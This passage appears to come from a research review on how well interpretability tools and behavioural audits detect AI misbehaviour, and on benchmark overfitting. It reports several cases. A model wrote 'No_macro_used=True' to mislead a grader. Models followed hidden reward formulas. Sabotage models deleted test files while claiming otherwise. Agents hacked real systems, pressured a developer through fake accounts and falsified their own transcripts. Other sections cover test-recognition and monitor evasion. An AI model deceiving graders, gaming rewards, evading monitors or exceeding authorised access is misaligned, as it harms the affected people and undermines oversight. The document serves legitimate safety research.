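In the same audit, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which raised the question of whether it was deceiving the user. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its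 answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to an answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active as the model read the problem, and they contributed more to the answer than a latent for 92 from the tool's result. This is good evidence of where the answer came from, but the conclusion about deception still depends on the wording of the NLA's descriptions.

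The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also used an NLA to examine a more worrying case. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. It didn't explain why in anything it wrote, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and suggested that the line was meant to mislead it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler case with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, then used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the couplet. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did, so the descriptions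 had captured something that influenced the model's choice. But this was a different model in an artificial setting, so the result does not confirm what Mythos Preview was thinking when it added the line.

### Guessing the causes without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing these by other means. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether an NLA had been needed to generate the hypotheses in four of their published cases. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper came out. Another model judged whether each guess matched the published cause.

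Three of the cases were the language switching, the ignored tool result and the rhyming couplet. In the fourth, called answer thrashing, a model had memorised a problem with an incorrect label, so it kept stating the wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one. The table shows how many times out of ten the published cause appeared among a model's guesses.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
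|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rhyming couplet | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Overall, the first guess was right in 57 of 80 attempts, and one of the first three guesses was right in 74. An auditor could therefore have got these ideas by asking a chatbot, which costs far less than training an NLA.

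The check somewhat favored the guessing models. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included helpful details. The couplet repeats an experiment Anthropic had already published on an older model, so the guessing models' training data may have described it.

Someone also has to work out which of the three guesses is right, and for the language switching that meant searching the training data. References to Russian appeared before any clue in the message, which was a good reason to look for translated prompts first. The NLA may have been more useful for choosing between explanations than for coming up with them. But CHIVE tests a similar choice, and NLAs did not help there.

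### Whether a model recognises a test

Researchers have much less to check a tool against when they ask what a model believes. Before releasing a model, they particularly want to know whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Lindsey's team investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the steering experiment described earlier. Misaligned behaviour rose in that experiment, which was a reason to trust the model's perfect test scores less, but Anthropic still released the model.

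For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to measure whether the model recognized that it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the NLA's descriptions called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

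To measure this across many tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. A language model checked the descriptions, and the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

The researchers could not compare the NLA's measurements with the model's actual beliefs, so they changed things that ought to affect those beliefs. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from recognizing tests, and rewrote test prompts to sound more natural. The measurements generally moved in the expected direction. For example, measured test awareness was no higher on any of the 11 rewritten tests than on the original, though some of the differences were within the noise.

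The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise level. The flag rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

The individual rates are less certain than this suggests. If the true rate in coding sessions were 10%, a sample of 50 transcripts would contain two or fewer flagged ones about 11% of the time. Grader errors also accumulate, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore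 use the rates only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Asking the model whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the model might lie or work out the answer only when asked. An NLA takes one activation as input, not the whole conversation, so it has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions.

The central difficulty with using these tools in audits is that researchers need them most when they have no other way to tell whether the answer is right. When they can check an answer by searching training data or editing a prompt, they could often have found it that way in the first place. *Would this change your answer?* notes that, for this reason, Anthropic mostly hedges such findings in the system cards, or reports, it published with Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.

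Researchers can roughly estimate a tool's reliability by using it on questions whose answers they can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than its claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. They could measure both patterns only for claims about the input text, and the patterns may not hold for claims about the model's assessment of that text.

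### The test with three saboteurs

Another way to assess an audit is to run it on models whose aims the organisers know. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on the three sabotage models and two harmless models mentioned earlier. All five came from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic. The sabotage models were trained on transcripts in which a model followed instructions to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting test files while claiming to tidy up code.

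The audit did not involve reading activations. Petri, the automated tester, first produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the examples of open sabotage he found are better evidence than the score.

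Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had detected the other two in individual transcripts, some of which included explicit statements of intent, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The saboteurs were harder to pick out because the harmless models behaved unusually badly. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released version of Sonnet 4.5 without a human reading the transcripts.

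The test shows that a behavioural audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. It did not include models that hide their aims, underperform subtly or behave well whenever they recognise a test. Interpretability might add most to an audit in these cases. To find out, Anthropic could repeat the game with such models and give only some of the auditors white-box tools.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases of real misbehaviour, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

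Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident among these and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no others as serious. Such a search needs only text, whereas describing activations across so many transcripts would take a huge amount of compute.

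The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

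Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team invested significantly in both investigations. Anthropic first responded before either was complete. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards and had already begun to make changes. The two assessments followed in September and October, so those first changes cannot have depended on their published findings.

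Interpretability could be more useful for explaining why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test, which the AISI incident left open. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test. Researchers could use steering to suppress test recognition in the newer models, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the bad behaviour returned. If it did, they would still have to rule out that the steering itself had caused it.

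Investigators of another major incident seem to have had only text to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and could not query the main model involved. Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report.

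Relying on text was risky because the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. However, OpenAI stated that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. A black-box tool would therefore probably have been enough in this case.

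### Monitors in use, and outside assessors

Developers worry that monitors of written reasoning will become less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team prioritized work in December 2026 that could improve safety within about 18 months.

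Activation probes, one of the simplest interpretability tools, are also the one that companies have most clearly put to use. They form the first layer of the system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). They check every token a model generates, as *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* explains, and pass suspicious activity to the later layers. These are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Probes need little enough computing to run on everything, and their mistakes matter less when later layers check their alarms.

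Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the same arrangement against misuse of their models. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two systems. Anthropic's probes read all layers of the model to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's read one middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks for those requests still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tested.

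Probes are well suited to detecting misuse because developers can collect labelled examples of harmful requests, but they have far fewer confirmed examples of a model secretly pursuing its own aims. Also, if developers penalised a model during training whenever a probe fired, the model might learn to misbehave in ways the probe does not detect.

Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. These could in principle reveal a problem for which nobody has labelled examples, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. False alarms could overwhelm staff. At the 4% rate in the NLA results for coding sessions, a monitor would flag 40,000 of every million sessions, far more than staff could investigate by hand. That rate comes from a research measure that was not designed as an alarm, and a production monitor may do much better.

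So far, most evidence about how these tools perform on the leading closed models comes from the companies that build both the tools and the models. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the interpretability company Goodfire and with three other assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. If Goodfire's scope includes the activations of models involved in an incident, Goodfire could examine evidence that the Hugging Face investigators did not have. It would still need a way to confirm what the activations appear to show.

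## Overfitting to fixed task suites

Real audits seldom have known answers, so developers repeatedly test changes to their tools on the same few benchmarks. This can raise a tool's score without making it more useful. Developers may try many versions and report one that scored well by chance, or adapt the tool to quirks of the benchmark that real tasks lack. When an agent performs the task, it may also reproduce answers from its training data.

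### The luckiest of many versions

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a tool, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will look, on average, 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points better than it is. The gain would probably disappear on a fresh test. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 3.5 points for five to about 8 for 150.

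In practice the bias is often smaller. If the versions' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 3 points, measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2. The winner then scores about 7.9 points above the average version, but half of that lead reflects true quality. Versions tested on the same items also share much of their error, since an unusually hard item lowers every score. For equally good versions whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the bias of 5.6 points falls by half.

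Some *SAEBench* tests are noisy enough that choosing the best-scoring SAE noticeably inflates its score. On TPP with 50 latents removed, Chanin's smallest reliable difference of 0.083 implies a standard error of about 0.03 per score. A developer who kept the best of 20 equally good SAEs would therefore overstate its score by about 0.056. Chanin's average score on this test was 0.094.

In the sparse-probing experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, validation scores overstated the benefit of SAE probes. These probes often scored best on the validation data but brought no average gain on the test data.

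A milder form of overfitting is common when researchers test a tool at several layers and report the best score. In their replication on the OLMo models, Wang and colleagues report the highest score over two layers for activation oracles and over three for the logit lens. If the layers were equally good, the best of two would be about 0.56 standard errors too high on average and the best of three about 0.85, which slightly favors the logit lens. *AxBench* avoids this problem by choosing steering strengths on one set of instructions and scoring them on another.

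### Tuning a tool on its own test

Anthropic used the reward-model game both to improve its July 2025 investigator agent and to measure the agent's success. It calls this "a form of dev/test contamination" and warns that the results may be unrepresentative, although it took measures against overfitting. The published win rates may therefore be too high. To check, Anthropic would have to test the finished agent on a hidden aim that wasn't used to develop it.

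Sheshadri and colleagues partly separated development from testing on AuditBench. They developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which cover six of the 14 behaviours. On these models they compared nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for the SAE filter and 15 for the logit lens. They judged each setting mainly by how often the output gave strong evidence of the planted behaviour.

The published averages seem to include these 12 models. The paper mentions no exclusion, and its count for the behaviour of deferring to users covers 64 runs, 16 on each of four models, two of which were development models. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe success rates "averaged across all models" in their announcement.

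Tuning on the 12 development models cannot have changed the overall averages much. If it had raised a tool's success rate on those models by 10 points, the average over all 56 would have risen by 2.1 points. However, six of the 12 belong to the easiest group of 14 models, the only group in which white-box tools helped on average. A 10-point rise on those six would raise the group's average by 4.3 points, which is most of its 6.7-point gain. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because another group also contains six development models and shows no such gain. The model on which the SAE helped the agent discover scepticism about AI regulation was also a development model. Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for every model, so anyone could recalculate the averages without the 12.

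A test can also contain clues that let a method score well without doing the task. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports such a clue in fuzzing, where a language model judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit a latent's description. In 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 latents from the public catalogue Neuronpedia, the program that builds the excerpts marks an average of about 1.9 tokens if the latent fires in the excerpt and about 3.6 if it does not. A rule that counts marks without reading the description had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models, but it needs to know how many marks the non-firing excerpts carry. Another rule, which uses only the unlabelled marks, scored 90.5%.

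The language models do not seem to have relied much on this clue. When Chen rebuilt the excerpts so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original graders, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. A published gap between two SAE dictionaries also barely changed. The existing scores may therefore be sound, and the risk lies in optimising against such data. Neuronpedia also cuts its excerpts so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. A small scoring model that Chen trained on these excerpts without descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. The model trained with descriptions still used them, since its score fell by more than half when Chen gave it a blank description.

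Goodhart's law suggests that optimising descriptions for these tests could also make them less specific. A description scores well if it predicts when its latent fires, even if it would fit many other latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents, spread over 18 layers of two models. McCann expects a model that writes descriptions to maximise the score to favour generic ones, but did not optimise descriptions to test this.

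McCann proposes dividing each description's score by the number of latents that share it. A developer could get around this by adding a different irrelevant word to each description. McCann also proposes a test that is harder to exploit, in which a judge has to use the description to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that activate only a similar one.

If developers tuned an SAE design on *SAEBench* and it then lost its lead on new tasks, that would be direct evidence of overfitting to the suite. Neither the original study nor Chanin's audit tested for this. Chanin's finding that better SAEs can score lower on SCR suggests how overfitting could happen, because a developer who tuned for SCR could choose worse SAEs. Matryoshka lost its advantage at removing cues in Pythia-160M, but this is weaker evidence because results can differ between models without any tuning.

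### Agents that know the answers

An agent that remembers the answer to a task can succeed even with a useless tool, and it can make a useful tool look unnecessary by succeeding without it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) investigates this problem in circuit analysis, where researchers work out what each part of a network contributes to a task. In the best-known example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relevant parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In 2022, researchers published an account of each head's role.

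Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it tools to apply the logit lens, swap activations between prompts, and see what each attention head attends to. They compared its explanations of six circuits with those experts had published, and the agent seemed competitive. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and designed no experiments, also seemed competitive.

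When asked what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, and not allowed to run experiments, Claude listed the heads and their roles from memory. This knowledge had not been apparent from its earlier work, in which it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and made mistakes. For some other circuits, Claude could guess plausible roles from the task alone.

The study mixed shuffled values into the experimental results to test whether the agent used its evidence at all. Accuracy changed little until shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. Memory therefore does not fully explain the agent's accuracy. The study shows that Claude knew one set of answers, but it does not measure how much that knowledge raised the score.

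Errors in the answer key can have the opposite effect and penalise a good agent. An earlier paper had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

They therefore proposed a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Heads that an agent groups together should therefore be more interchangeable than heads from different groups. In all five circuits they tested, the experts' groups scored better than random ones, and the agent's groups fell in between on average. The check applies only to the grouping, so an agent could pass it and still describe each group wrongly.

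Auditing benchmarks have the same weakness once their answers are public, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked an auditor that did not know the reward-model game. AuditBench is more exposed because its paper lists all 14 behaviours and its targets call themselves PRISM-4, which makes the test easy to recognise. An agent that used its ten allowed guesses to name ten of the 14 behaviours at random would succeed 71% of the time without messaging the target, whereas the best tool achieved 58.0%. The published runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the benchmark, so memorised answers cannot explain those results, but they could easily distort a rerun with a newer agent.

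### Does reuse distort rankings?

Evidence from image recognition is somewhat reassuring about overfitting to a fixed test set. Researchers had compared classifiers on the same public test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images by closely following the original procedures. The classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning on the old ones.

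The reassurance may not extend to much smaller tests. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a classifier that gets 75% of them right has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the best of 20 equally good classifiers would score about 0.4 points too high by chance. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours. With the standard error of 6.7 points from the earlier example, the best of 20 equally good tools would score about 12 points too high.

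Scaffolded text completion's lead of 22.5 points over chat alone is too large for such a bias to explain, but the bias could explain most of the differences between the leading tools. The same caution applies to SCR, which uses eight class pairs.

The experiment by Recht and colleagues was also narrow in scope, since the new images came from the same procedure as the old ones. The equivalent for AuditBench would be to plant new behaviours using its own training methods. If the ranking of tools held up, researchers would know that it did not depend on the original 14 behaviours, but still not whether it held for flaws that nobody had planted.

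### Automated tuning

Agents can now try far more versions of a tool than a person would. Claude Code tried versions of the *Pando* predictor for Zhong and colleagues at less than $8 each, testing them only on car-buying models that gave no explanations. The researchers checked each improvement on other scenarios and on models that gave false explanations. The table shows the final version's gain over RelP, the best existing tool, in percentage points.

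| Models | Gain in accuracy | Gain in identifying the rule's fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Car-buying, no explanation (used for tuning) | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Other scenarios | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| False explanations | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The gains are largest on the models used for tuning, as expected from mild overfitting, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the pattern could be noise. If the repeated checks on the other models influenced the choice of which version to report, the gains on those models are also slightly too high.

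A neighbouring field offers clearer evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods that reduce faults such as flattery and deception. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and saw how each scored on a set of benchmarks. In 26 cases an agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. They also warn that their comparison with human ideas favours the agents, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

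When the agents tuned on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is direct evidence of overfitting, although the benchmarks tested training methods rather than interpretability tools. When the agents tuned on three to five benchmarks per fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, for all ten faults. A varied test suite therefore seems to protect against overfitting.

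*Agentic-imodels* (2026) applies automated tuning to interpretability, but for data analysis rather than for reading a network's activations. A coding agent designs predictive models and refines them using a score for how well a language model can interpret them. The agent could learn to exploit that score, so the results on a separate benchmark are more convincing. On that benchmark, four data-analysis agents did 8–73% better with the new models than with standard interpretability tools.

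A long search through versions of a tool should turn up at least one that does well by chance, which makes positive results less trustworthy and negative results more trustworthy. In *Would this change your answer?*, the tools still gave no benefit after an overnight search for better prompts and settings, which is stronger evidence against them than a single failed attempt would have been. The same applies to the SAE-based ideas that Claude Code tried and discarded on *Pando*.

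### Private and fresh tests

Developers cannot easily tune a tool on examples they never see. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides private test sets for two common interpretability jobs: finding the circuit a model uses for a task, and finding where an activation holds a particular intermediate result, such as the digit to carry in an addition. Developers tune their methods on public examples and submit them for scoring on the private ones. In the Mary-and-John task, the private sentences use names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test sentences. Mueller and colleagues also chose two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them.

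*MIB*'s scoring removes a setting that developers could otherwise tune. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another when run as the circuit alone, as the full network N, or as ∅, a version with every part knocked out. A developer could make a method look better by choosing a favourable circuit size, so *MIB* combines the results for ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. On the second job, SAE latents did no better than single neurons, and a method trained with labels did best, as on *RAVEL*.

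A method can overfit to a benchmark even when the test examples are private, because it can adapt to the sentence pattern that public and private examples share. Each submission also reveals a score, so a developer who submits 20 versions can pick the one that scored highest by chance, unless the organisers limit submissions.

For auditing games, the equivalent is to plant new behaviours and keep them secret until testing ends. An agent could not have read about these behaviours, and developers could not have tuned their tools on the models. This is expensive, because AuditBench trains four large models for each behaviour. If the training methods stay the same, the new models may carry the same traces of training as the old ones, and a tool that had adapted to those traces would still do well. The training methods therefore need to change along with the behaviours.

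Researchers who preregister a study commit to an analysis before they see the results, which limits the number of attempts. Chen found the rule based on unlabelled marks by exploring the data, so its score of 90.5% could have been partly luck. Luck evidently contributed little, because the rule scored 90.2% in a preregistered test on 500 new latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

However, a preregistered test can still be insensitive. Chen also preregistered a test of whether the position clue changes the ranking of latents, and found no evidence of such harm. But when Chen planted the clue in half the latents, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

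Newly found natural behaviours offer the best protection against remembered answers, because nobody will have written about them before the test. CHIVE can search for them in each new model with few resources. They also avoid the problems of planted behaviours.

Developers could still overfit to the procedure that generates the cases. CHIVE keeps only edits with large or negligible effects, and a tool tuned over many rounds could adapt to that selection even if every case were new. Developers would need to reserve some cases, ideally of a different kind, for a final test. Chen and colleagues did this with their automated researchers. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Petri's open-ended audits, which they had not used in making the choice.
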